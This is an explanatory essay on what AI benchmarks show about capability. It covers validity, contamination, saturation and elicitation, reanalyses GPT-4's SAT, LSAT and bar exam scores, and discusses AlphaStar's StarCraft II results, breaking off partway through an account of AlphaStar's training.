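# What public benchmarks such as the SAT and StarCraft show about AI capability, and where internal benchmarks are needed

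## What a benchmark score is supposed to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. AI companies publish scores when they release a new model, the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. Journalists repeat the scores, and customers use them to choose products. The European Union's AI Act also lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues point out in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025). Some of the best-known tests come from outside AI. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took the SAT and the bar exam, and DeepMind's AlphaStar played the video game StarCraft II against people.

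People care about benchmark scores mainly as evidence of capability, meaning what a system can do under suitable conditions.

### From tasks to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains the parts of a benchmark using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. GSM8K dates from 2021 and became a standard test for language models, the AI systems that produce text. The benchmark is meant to measure an ability, here multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task used to test this ability is to read a word problem and give a short answer. A metric then turns the answers into a score, which for GSM8K is the share that exactly match the key. People make a claim about the ability based on that score.

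Any of these steps can fail. The task may be a poor measure of the intended skill, because a GSM8K problem also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a model that reasons correctly but multiplies badly loses the mark. The model may also be recalling answers from memory. Models scored markedly lower on new questions in the style of GSM8K, and Bean and colleagues think this is probably because the original questions were in the training data. Marking can also go wrong when a program that requires an exact match rejects a correct answer in an unexpected format, or when the question itself is faulty.

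Figures on faulty questions also need careful reading. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, gives GSM8K an invalid-question rate of 42%. The chart behind that figure plots "precision at 50", which ordinarily means the share of the fifty most suspicious questions that turn out to be invalid. On that reading, 21 of those fifty questions were invalid, which is a much smaller problem than 42% of the whole test being invalid.

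Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate the final claim with a hypothetical system that answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. One might conclude from this score that the system can also do linear algebra exercises from a textbook, which is a fairly short step. Concluding from the same score that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is a longer step, since human reasoning also takes common sense and the ability to adapt. So it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without saying for which claim, and a test too weak to support an ambitious claim may still be good enough for a modest one.

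### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can measure directly. One method is to check whether tests of the same trait agree with each other more than tests of different traits do.

Desai, Truong and colleagues tried this on AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable or bunched up, and measured how similarly each pair of the remaining 48 ranked the models. Tests of "reasoning" often agreed with tests of "knowledge" as closely as they did with other reasoning tests. A company that reports high scores on both may therefore be reporting much the same thing twice.

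BBQ tests for social bias with questions like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. In the same paper, accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on the reasoning tests more closely than scores on the other bias tests. The paper acknowledges that it did not separate out general ability, which could raise many scores at once and produce some of this pattern by itself.

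To study how much care benchmark makers take over validity, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, a language model screened those down to 522, and human readers selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine experts then coded the papers using a common questionnaire, which covered what ability the benchmark was meant to measure, how that ability was defined, where the tasks came from, how scoring worked, and what evidence supported the conclusions. Most papers had a single main reviewer. In a sample of 46 papers that were reviewed twice, agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the study's percentages are approximate.

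Most of the papers, 78.2%, defined what they meant to measure. But 47.8% of the definitions were contested, because the field has several rival meanings for the term or no clear one, as with "harmlessness". The paper's recommendations section gives 38.2% as the share of benchmarks that reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, though its results section gives 42.6% for earlier benchmarks alone. Reuse matters because the questions were chosen for another purpose. For example, the AIME, an American maths contest that forbids calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a model can do harder arithmetic.

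The benchmarks were weakest on statistics, with only 16.0% including uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. For the rest, readers can't tell from the paper whether the top model's lead was due to chance. Just 53.4% came with any evidence that the benchmark measures what it should.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability they want to measure, stop unrelated skills from affecting the score, and choose tasks that represent the whole range of that ability rather than using whatever is convenient. They should state the limits of reused data, check for leaked questions and keep some in reserve, and report statistical uncertainty. They should also study the models' errors, because a reasoning test does not measure reasoning if most failures are formatting mistakes. Finally, they should explain why the test is relevant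 to the ability. Their review covers only conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark that was sound when new can stop being so. One cause is contamination, which means that the benchmark's tasks or answers appear in a model's training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test questions get in. A crawler may copy the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials may work through the problems. Practice questions used in later training may resemble the test, and some developers include test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard. Filters that delete exact copies still let paraphrases through. A benchmark can also lose value without contamination. Bean and colleagues observe that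 when everyone tries to improve on the same test, the techniques that survive are the ones that happen to suit it.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument with a limited range. The test cannot distinguish a weak model from a very weak one if every task is too hard, or a strong model from a very strong one if every task is too easy.

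Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues put a number on this in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). They take the gap between the best model's score and the fifth-best model's, and divide it by the standard error of the gap, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. With R for the result, the saturation index is

S = exp(−R²)

S is close to 1 when the top five models' scores are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are clearly different. The standard error is calculated from the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few huge tests do not distort the results. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 96% and the fifth-best scores 92%. The standard error is then about 7.5 percentage points, R (the gap divided by the standard error) is 0.53, and S is 0.75. An S of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 29 of the 60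 widely used benchmarks in the study reached that level.

The square root has a large effect on S here. If all 400 questions count at full value, the same two scores give an S of about 0.003, which means hardly any saturation. Across the paper's sample, changing this choice left the ranking of benchmarks much the same, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation band. The "nearly half" figure therefore depends heavily on a convention.

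If a test is valid, saturation means that models have mastered the task it measures. This is a useful result, even though the test can no longer rank the best models.

### Who can see the questions

GSM8K is a public benchmark, meaning that its tasks are published, so anyone can run it or train on it. A private benchmark has hidden tasks but published results, and an outside body usually runs it. *M-GATE* (2026), a private test of grammar and translation, has a hidden test set and a public leaderboard. Only sample questions that do not count towards the score are released, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce the results. Hiding the tasks guards against contamination, but it is less clear that it delays saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, but their sample included only four private ones, so they could easily have missed one.

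An internal benchmark is a measure that an AI developer builds and runs itself, and may or may not report. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has paid contractors to chat with two models at once and pick the better reply. A bespoke evaluation is a test built to answer one question or support one decision, whoever runs it, so an internal benchmark can also be bespoke. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. NIST has also published a four-stage method for organisations that want to design an assessment around their own goals.

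### Elicitation

A score depends both on the model and on elicitation, the tester's effort to get the model to perform as well as it can. A tester might reword the instructions, allow several attempts and keep the best, or put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. With a scaffold, a model can work as an agent, a system that uses tools over many steps to finish a task, for example by running code or browsing the web.

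The gains from elicitation can be large. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, cites research in which such techniques helped as much as using five to twenty times the computing power in training. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on one coding test, and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. *Frontier Lag* (2026) therefore says that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

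Testers can fit their method too closely to a test by adjusting the instructions until the model does well on a set of questions, then reporting its score on those same questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governmental members, counts this among the most common and most consequential mistakes. Its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests adjusting the instructions on 70 to 80% of the questions and keeping the rest for the final run.

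A model that passes an uncontaminated test without cheating has shown that it can do the tasks, but one that fails may still have the ability if the tester went about it the wrong way. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, told an interviewer from *Asterisk* magazine that he would be "not very" confident that a capability was absent after a team had searched for it and found nothing.

### Bowman's three conditions

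That exchange comes from *Intelligence Testing*, a 2023 interview with Bowman and Schiefer. In it, Bowman also said he would want a measure of AI progress to be unsaturated, to correlate with how useful the model would be as a general-purpose tool, and to be comparable across companies. He knew of no measure that met all three criteria.

Broad public tests such as MMLU, which has thousands of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, allowed comparison between companies, and on some of them models could still improve their scores. But these tests were often very different from the tasks people wanted AI systems to do. Anthropic's internal evaluations were closer to real use, though their results were hard to compare with those from other companies or other years.

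These conditions are in tension. Comparison requires a fixed test that every company can run, but every company can also practise for such a test, which pushes it toward saturation. Usefulness depends on what users ask for, which changes over time, and judging it often takes people. Schiefer's colleague was describing the tests of 2023, but the same tensions apply in any year.

### What people ask of a score

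The International Network advises testers to decide why they are testing before they choose a test. The advice matters because people use the same table of scores to answer quite different questions.

People often use a benchmark to find out which model is better. This requires testing the models under the same conditions and on enough questions. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used test of graduate-level science, has only 198 questions. When Epoch AI ran one model on it with varying prompts and settings, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. A lead of three or four points on such a test may be no evidence that one model is better.

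Measuring how fast AI is progressing is harder, because it requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that most scores have no natural units. A rise from 40% to 50% may not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 80% to 90%, because scores depend on how many easy and hard tasks the benchmark's makers happened to include. An upward bend in a chart of scores may therefore reflect the mix of tasks rather than faster progress.

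Comparing models with people requires a human baseline, which 32.4% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review had. It also requires measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way for models as for people. For example, a person who does well on an exam with easy arithmetic can usually do harder arithmetic too, given time, but a language model that does well on the same exam may not be able to.

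Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) opens with the question of whether AI can do a particular job. Most benchmarks have used narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug or writing a report, while jobs are messier and more open-ended. Epoch AI's most realistic example is a working café that an AI agent owns and operates, which is closer to a case study than to a benchmark.

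Benchmarks are also used to judge how dangerous a model is. For this purpose, underestimating a model is the worse mistake, so eliciting its full ability matters more than comparing models on equal terms. Two items on Epoch AI's list make an upper limit on ability difficult to establish. One is whether AI can learn on the fly, since a system that improves through repeated attempts may become more capable than it was when tested before release. The other is how much a system gains from longer thinking, because an ability that costs too much to use today may soon be affordable. The list also includes whether AI can carry out AI research, which is relevant to danger because some forms of automated research could lead to runaway growth in capabilities.

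The remaining five questions on the list are mostly about where AI is heading and why. Epoch AI wants to know whether AI is advancing in areas where it expects large economic effects, such as cybersecurity and the use of ordinary computer programs, and whether the gap between leading and trailing models is the same in every field. It also asks why scores on unrelated benchmarks rise together. Companies may be working on each field separately and improving them all at once, or there may be a general factor somewhat like IQ in people. Another question is how far skills learned through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, carry over to unfamiliar tasks. The last is whether AI can come up with new ideas. Epoch AI does not expect a score to be enough to answer this, so it collects unsolved mathematical problems that seem likely to need a new idea and hopes that any solution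 from an AI will be worth reading.

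## Human exams: GPT-4's SAT and bar exam results

The simplest way to compare a model with people seems to be to give it an exam that people already take. Most Americans have a rough idea of what 700 on the SAT means, because colleges have long used the test to judge applicants' reading, writing and maths. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) listed 34 exam results for the model next to those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. They included the SAT, the LSAT, which American law schools use for admissions, and the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. The table gives these scores with OpenAI's estimated percentiles, meaning the share of human test takers who score lower.

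| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SAT reading and writing (out of 800) | 710 (93rd percentile) | 670 (87th) |
| SAT maths (out of 800) | 700 (89th) | 590 (70th) |
| LSAT (out of 180) | 163 (88th) | 149 (40th) |
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 298 (about 90th) | 213 (about 10th) |

In its launch announcement, OpenAI described GPT-4's results as "human-level performance" on professional and academic benchmarks and gave the bar exam as an example. In the same sentence, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios", but the bar exam result became far better known than this caveat.

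Some other results were much weaker. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam, or on two Advanced Placement English exams, which high school pupils take for college credit. Semafor's *Here’s how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* pointed this out at the time. GPT-4 also ranked in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a programming contest website. It scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a maths contest for high school pupils, slightly worse than GPT-3.5's 36.

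### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on simulated exams, using either recent official papers that were publicly available or practice exams from purchased study guides published in 2022 and 2023. For multiple-choice questions, it showed the model worked answers from a similar exam, then had it write an explanation and choose a letter. OpenAI usually obtained two versions of each exam, adjusting its method on one and running the other once for the final score.

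GPT-4 answered each free-response question once. One or two contractors with relevant experience of marking essays graded the answers that depended on writing quality, and OpenAI graded the rest using official guidelines. OpenAI converted the number of correct answers into an SAT score using a chart from an official sample test, which a test-preparation website had republished. The percentiles for most exams came from published score distributions.

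OpenAI also checked for contamination. It removed spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random strings of 50 characters, and searched for them in the training data. It flagged the question if any string matched. It then calculated a second score without the flagged questions and published the lower of the two scores.

This check flagged 7% of the SAT maths questions, 12% of the SAT reading and writing questions, 39% of the LSAT and none of the bar exam. GPT-4's SAT maths score was 710 with the flagged questions and 700 without them, so OpenAI published 700. Removing the flagged questions from the LSAT raised the score from 163 to 169, because GPT-4 answered 64% of them correctly, compared with 84% of the others. OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect overall.

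The method had weaknesses, some of which OpenAI acknowledged. The search could miss a question if its wording in the training data was slightly different. It also looked only for the question or its accompanying text, not the answer, so a match does not prove that the model had seen the solution. OpenAI did not check the much smaller dataset it used in the later stage of training, when human feedback shapes the model's responses.

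### How GPT-4 took the bar exam

A separate team, which included legal scholars and staff of the legal software company Casetext, gave GPT-4 the bar exam and described the work in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024). The exam takes people 12 hours over two days. Of its 400 points, half come from 200 multiple-choice questions, 120 from six essay questions, and 80 from two practical tasks. In each practical task, candidates receive a case file and a small library of legal materials and write a document such as a memo.

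For the multiple-choice part, the team bought a full-length practice exam made from official past questions. The essays and practical tasks came from the July 2022 exam, which took place after most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Unlike human candidates, the models got each essay question split into its parts, which the team asked one at a time and lightly reworded as complete sentences. GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which ran on a version of GPT-3.5, both gave more detailed answers this way.

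GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 49.2% for ChatGPT and an average of 68% for human students. GPT-4 did better than the students in five of seven subjects, with its largest lead in the law of evidence, and worse in constitutional law and torts (the law of wrongs such as negligence). Two of the paper's authors, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded the written answers together. They gave GPT-4 an average of 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the practical tasks, where 4 is generally a pass.

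GPT-4 scored 297 points in total, one fewer than OpenAI reported. The pass mark ranges from 260 to 273 by state, so GPT-4 passed everywhere that uses the exam. It would probably have passed even with much lower marks for its writing, because a strong multiple-choice result can make up for weak essays.

### Better than 90% of whom?

The organisation that writes the Uniform Bar Exam does not publish percentiles for it. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI's report gave no source for GPT-4's 90th-percentile result. Katz and colleagues mentioned "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration" in a footnote to an early draft of their paper. The best-known charts of this kind come from Illinois, which used to publish percentiles for its own, similar exam. Its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

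But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and people who retake it score much lower on average. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile on the latest July chart Martínez could find.

July takers also include some people who are repeating the exam, about 23% nationally. To compare GPT-4 with first-time takers only, Martínez had to estimate their scores, and he assumed that these follow a bell curve. First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The examiners scale the written half to match, so he took the average total to be twice that, or 287.6. He then worked out the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, from the pass mark and pass rate in New York:

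σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the average score, and z is how many standard deviations the pass mark is from the average, based on the share of people who failed. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points above the average. Martínez put that score at the 62nd percentile, which implies a standard deviation of about 34 points, so GPT-4 scored only about 0.3 standard deviations above the average first-time test-taker.

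Finally, he compared GPT-4 with people who had passed, by removing everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. He reports GPT-4 at about the 48th percentile of this group in his abstract, but at the 45th in his table. The table is probably right, since a standard deviation of 34 points gives about the 45th percentile.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
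|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The right comparison group depends on the question. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as favouring first-time takers, or those who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with lawyers. Nobody seems to have argued for using February takers.

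The 15th percentile for the written half is probably too low. Martínez calculated it after removing everyone who scored below 135 on that half, but some lawyers scored below 135 on their essays and made up the difference on the multiple-choice questions. Leaving them out lowers GPT-4's percentile.

The written score itself is also in doubt. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* points out that official graders use a detailed marking guide, train for the job, and practise on a shared set of essays until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's answers with sample "good" answers from Maryland, whose own marks are unknown, and they knew which answers came from a model. They say they graded conservatively, and that outside lawyers who saw some of the answers gave marks at least as high. Even so, small errors matter, because a written score nine points lower would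 move GPT-4 from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time test-takers on that half.

Martínez did confirm the multiple-choice result. He ran the questions 50 times with various settings and got an average of 75.6% correct, almost exactly the original figure. But GPT-4's rank depended heavily on the prompt. With a bare request to answer the question, it got 70.9% right, which is the 64th percentile among first-time takers. With worked examples and more guidance, it got 79.5%, the 87th percentile.

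None of this changes the finding that GPT-4 passed. Martínez's corrections also lower GPT-3.5's score, to about the 2nd percentile of first-time test takers. This makes the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 about 60 percentile points instead of 80, which he still calls impressive.

### Memory and real work

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more basic criticism in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They argued that even an accurate percentile would show little about what GPT-4 could do for a lawyer.

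Narayanan and Kapoor first objected that GPT-4 might have memorised answers. Their best evidence came from Codeforces. Another researcher, Horace He, had found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. They then tried easy problems from 2021. GPT-4, whose training data ended in September of that year, regularly solved problems published before 5 September but none published after 12 September. When they gave GPT-4 only the title of a problem, it produced a link to the contest the problem came from.

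This shows that GPT-4 had memorised some programming problems, but OpenAI's published Codeforces score was based on recent problems and was very low. Narayanan and Kapoor could not cleanly compare old and new questions for the other exams. They did show that OpenAI's check was weak, because a 50-character search would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. A later section details how contamination can affect a coding benchmark.

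The objection is weakest for the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves noted that the test was probably new to GPT-4, and the essays were newer than most of its training data. The practical tasks are also hard to pass from memory, because they are set in an imaginary state and candidates must apply the law in the file provided, even where it differs from real law. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle with these tasks and were surprised by how well it did.

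Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection, which they considered more serious, was that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. The bar exam gives much more weight to knowledge of the law than to practical skills, which are harder to test in a standard way. Language models are good at recalling knowledge because they are trained on huge amounts of text. A model may also have been trained on many similar questions, and so may need less reasoning than a person to reach the same answer. It could then fail to answer well when a client asks about a new technology or a court decision from last week.

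Martínez adds that people take the exam closed-book, whereas a model effectively has access to its training data. The Uniform Bar Exam also covers general legal principles rather than the law of any particular state, so even a person who does well on it has more to learn before practising.

The bar exam is still some evidence of legal ability, since a model that knew no law would be a poor legal assistant. But knowing the law is only part of a lawyer's job, and human lawyers have years of law school in addition to the exam. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest studying professionals while they use AI tools in their work. Benchmarks made from paid work, covered below, are another way to narrow the gap between the exam and the job.

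### Why the same score can mean different things

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, turn this worry into a general argument against giving human tests to AI. They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Their argument starts from how psychologists and exam boards make tests. Test makers decide what trait they want to measure, write questions that should reflect it, and try the questions on a sample of the people the test is for. They then check statistically whether the answers vary with the trait as expected, and drop or rewrite questions that don't work. The finished test is fitted to that population, and even a good test can fail outside it. The SAT, for example, would be a poor way to assess young children.

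The paper describes a person's score on one question with this equation:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Xᵢ is the score on question i, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the trait, such as mathematical ability. The loading λᵢ is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one unit, αᵢ is the expected score when the trait is at zero, and εᵢ is random noise. Test makers estimate α and λ from people's answers, so the same values may not apply to a language model.

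The condition for comparing two groups is measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues use a definition from 1993 by the statistician William Meredith. A test X is measurement invariant for a group g if, for every level y of the trait,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F describes how likely each possible score is. In words, once you know how much of the trait someone has, learning their group should not change the scores you expect from them.

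To see what happens when this fails, take an invented example. Suppose that mathematical ability means the number of long, unfamiliar problems out of ten that someone can solve. To keep things simple, apply the equation to the whole SAT maths score and ignore the noise. For students, let the score be

400 + 50ξ

A student with 700 can then solve six of the ten problems. Now suppose that a model has seen so many exam-style questions in training that it scores 200 points higher than a student of equal ability:

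600 + 50ξ

A model that scores 700 can solve only two of the problems. An employer who knows from experience what students who score 700 can do would expect far too much of the model. Invariance fails here because a student with the same ability as the model, say ξ = 2, scores only 500.

The loading could also differ. If a model's score rose by 20 points for each extra problem it could solve, and a student's by 50, a gain of 100 points would mean five more problems for the model but two for the student. So the mismatch can lead people to underrate a model's progress as well as overrate its ability.

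Sühr and colleagues give a real example from personality testing. One questionnaire includes a question about whether people are inventive and find clever ways to do things, which is meant to reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the question's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6%.

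This result does not settle the matter for exams, because it concerns personality. It is not clear that a model has the trait being measured, whereas a maths question has a right answer that a model either finds or doesn't. The researchers also treat 100 runs of a single model as 100 individuals, which they admit is open to dispute, and they had to leave out 18 of the questions because GPT-4 always gave the same answer. They have not shown how much the SAT or the bar exam misjudges a model. They argue that anyone who compares models with people needs evidence of invariance, and OpenAI did not provide any.

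Time limits are one reason to expect an exam score to show different things about a person and a language model. The bar exam gives people an average of 1 minute 48 seconds for each multiple-choice question, so a good score also reflects speed and stamina. Alexander (2024) reports in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that GPT-4 finished the whole test in six minutes. A person who passed at that speed would be extraordinary, but speed comes easily to a language model and is weak evidence of its other abilities.

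### The case for using exams anyway

Exams do have advantages over many benchmarks made for AI. Most readers know roughly what they involve, and human results are available for comparison. Their makers didn't have AI systems in mind and had no stake in how one would score. In 2023, exam scores also showed a real improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 that casual users might have missed. OpenAI said the difference between the two models could be subtle in casual conversation.

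The last of these is the strongest. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on most of the exams in OpenAI's table, including the bar exam, where contamination is unlikely to explain the improvement. On the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, OpenAI's models had become much better at whatever the questions measure. Guessing gives 25%, the GPT-3 model of 2020 got 34.2%, two versions of GPT-3.5 got 45.1% and 49.2%, and GPT-4 got 75.7%.

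This conclusion does not require measurement invariance between models and people. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models well. They cite image recognition research in which scientists rebuilt two well-known tests with new images. The models' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed the same.

They add that such rankings are reliable only when the models learned from the same data. AI companies use different data, and one that trains heavily on legal text will gain more on a law exam than its rivals, even if its model is no better in general. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from one company, which says it did not train them specifically for the exams, so comparing them is safer than comparing models from two companies.

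The other advantages are weaker answers to the objection. Familiarity can mislead, because readers know what a score means for a student and tend to assume it means the same for a model. Human reference scores are useful only if they come from a relevant group, and changing the group moved GPT-4's bar exam result from the 90th percentile to the 45th. Others wrote the questions, but OpenAI chose which exams to run and which result to put in the first paragraph of its announcement, though to its credit it also published the bad results.

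Tests designed without AI in mind also don't check for mistakes that models make and people rarely do, such as inventing sources. A multiple-choice question gives a candidate no opportunity to cite a nonexistent case. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom an American judge punished for citing cases that an AI system had made up. Nothing suggests that these lawyers had relied on GPT-4's exam score, but they could not have learned of this risk from a bar exam result.

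GPT-4's 2023 exam results were good evidence that it was better than GPT-3.5 at answering exam questions, and some evidence that it had broader knowledge and better reasoning. They were poor evidence that it could work as a lawyer, or that it was more capable than 90% of lawyers.

### A perfect LSAT score

Later models far exceeded these results, but the evidence for the SAT is messy. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) gave a practice SAT to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that year, and reported about 91% on one section and 87% on the other. It listed similar figures for GPT-4, 88.75% and 87.5%, but these are GPT-4's SAT scores of 710 and 700 divided by 800. SAT scores start at 200, so dividing by 800 does not give the share of correct answers, and the comparison shows very little about how much the models improved.

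The LSAT evidence is much better. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, April 2026) reported the first documented case of a language model answering every question on an official LSAT correctly. Ku gave the test's 77 multiple-choice questions, 50 on logical reasoning and 27 on reading comprehension, to eight models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got all 77 right. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each missed one, which still converts to the maximum score of 180. The median score among people admitted to Harvard Law School is 174.

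Memorisation is not a plausible explanation this time. The test dates from April 2025, after the training data of all eight models ended. Ku also gave the models ten older tests, with 1,037 questions that they might have seen. The leading models' scores on the new test were within three percentage points of their scores on the old ones. The LSAT also requires no knowledge of law, so a model cannot do well on it just by knowing statutes.

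A perfect score still owes something to luck. When Ku changed the instructions, Kimi K2 Thinking got 76 questions right with one version and 74 with another, while DeepSeek-R1 went from 76 to 77. On the ten older tests, Kimi K2 Thinking answered 97.2% correctly. A model with that accuracy would get a perfect score on a 77-question test about 11% of the time:

0.972⁷⁷ ≈ 0.11

The best models now make only one or two mistakes in a hundred questions. This matters more than the one or two perfect runs, which are unsurprising given several strong models and three sets of instructions.

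Ku concludes from this that exceptional analytic ability is "no longer exclusive to human cognition", arguing that a 180 is a well-tested sign of such ability because LSAT scores are the best single predictor of first-year law school grades. But the studies behind that prediction were done on human students, and nobody has done the same studies for models. This is the problem of measurement invariance again, and a higher score doesn't solve it. Ku does show that models can solve new logic and reading problems at the level of the best human candidates, which weakens the suspicion that they succeed only by remembering answers.

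The LSAT is now saturated as a comparison of leading models. Four of the eight models would receive the maximum score of 180, and the test has no harder questions to separate them. It still distinguishes them from much weaker models. Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got only 56% and 53%.

Researchers can also use the test to study what makes a model succeed. Ku switched off the reasoning step in the two models that allowed it. On the new test, GPT-5 fell from 98.7% to 93.5%, and Claude Opus 4 from 98.7% to 90.9%. On the larger set of older questions, the drops were smaller (3.4 and 2.5 points) but too consistent to be due to chance. For Claude Opus 4, almost all of the loss was in logical reasoning rather than reading comprehension.

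A perfect score on the LSAT's multiple-choice section leaves much of legal work untested, including drafting contracts, giving advice and arguing in court. Ku warns that models may perform very differently when they have to write out legal reasoning.

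## A video game: AlphaStar at StarCraft II

A competitive game avoids some of the problems with exams. One player wins and the other loses, so nobody has to grade an essay. The opponent can also look for weaknesses and change plans during the test. Researchers have tested AI on chess and Go for decades, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, chose the video game StarCraft II for one of its best-known projects.

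StarCraft II is a war game, usually for two players. Each player gathers resources, builds a base, researches technology and raises an army to destroy the other's base. Players choose one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies.

In StarCraft, unlike chess, a "fog of war" hides most of the map, so players must send out scouts to learn what the opponent is doing. There are no turns, so a player who stops to think loses time. An early choice may decide a battle much later, and an AI system must take thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won. At each step it has up to 10²⁶ possible actions, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019).

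Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, adds a practical reason for choosing StarCraft II. The game is popular, so DeepMind could test its system against very strong players, and many people would understand how hard the task was.

### Two results from 2019

DeepMind obtained AlphaStar's two best-known results under different conditions. On 24 January 2019, it announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals in secret matches the month before. AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0, with TLO playing Protoss instead of his usual race. A week later, it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a higher-ranked Protoss specialist, 5–0. On the day of the announcement, MaNa won a live game against a new version that had to view the map through a movable camera, as people do.

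In October 2019, DeepMind reported that a later version of AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level with all three races. Grandmaster rank is reserved for the top 200 players in each region. This version had played anonymously on the official game server and ranked above 99.8% of active players. It had to view the map through the game's camera, and DeepMind limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, after taking advice from TLO.

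The October result is better evidence, because AlphaStar faced many opponents under tighter limits. But it does not show that AlphaStar could beat the world's best players. One active player in 500 still ranked higher, and most people on a public server are amateurs. Before DeepMind published the result, Korzekwa looked at accounts that players suspected were AlphaStar. He estimated that they were winning most of their games against Grandmasters but would not have been favourites in a rematch with TLO.

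### How DeepMind trained it

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar's neural network to imitate people by predicting what a player would do next in records of human games. This alone made it better than 84% of active players. DeepMind thought that without this training AlphaStar would have almost no chance of finding good strategies, because there were too many possible actions to try.

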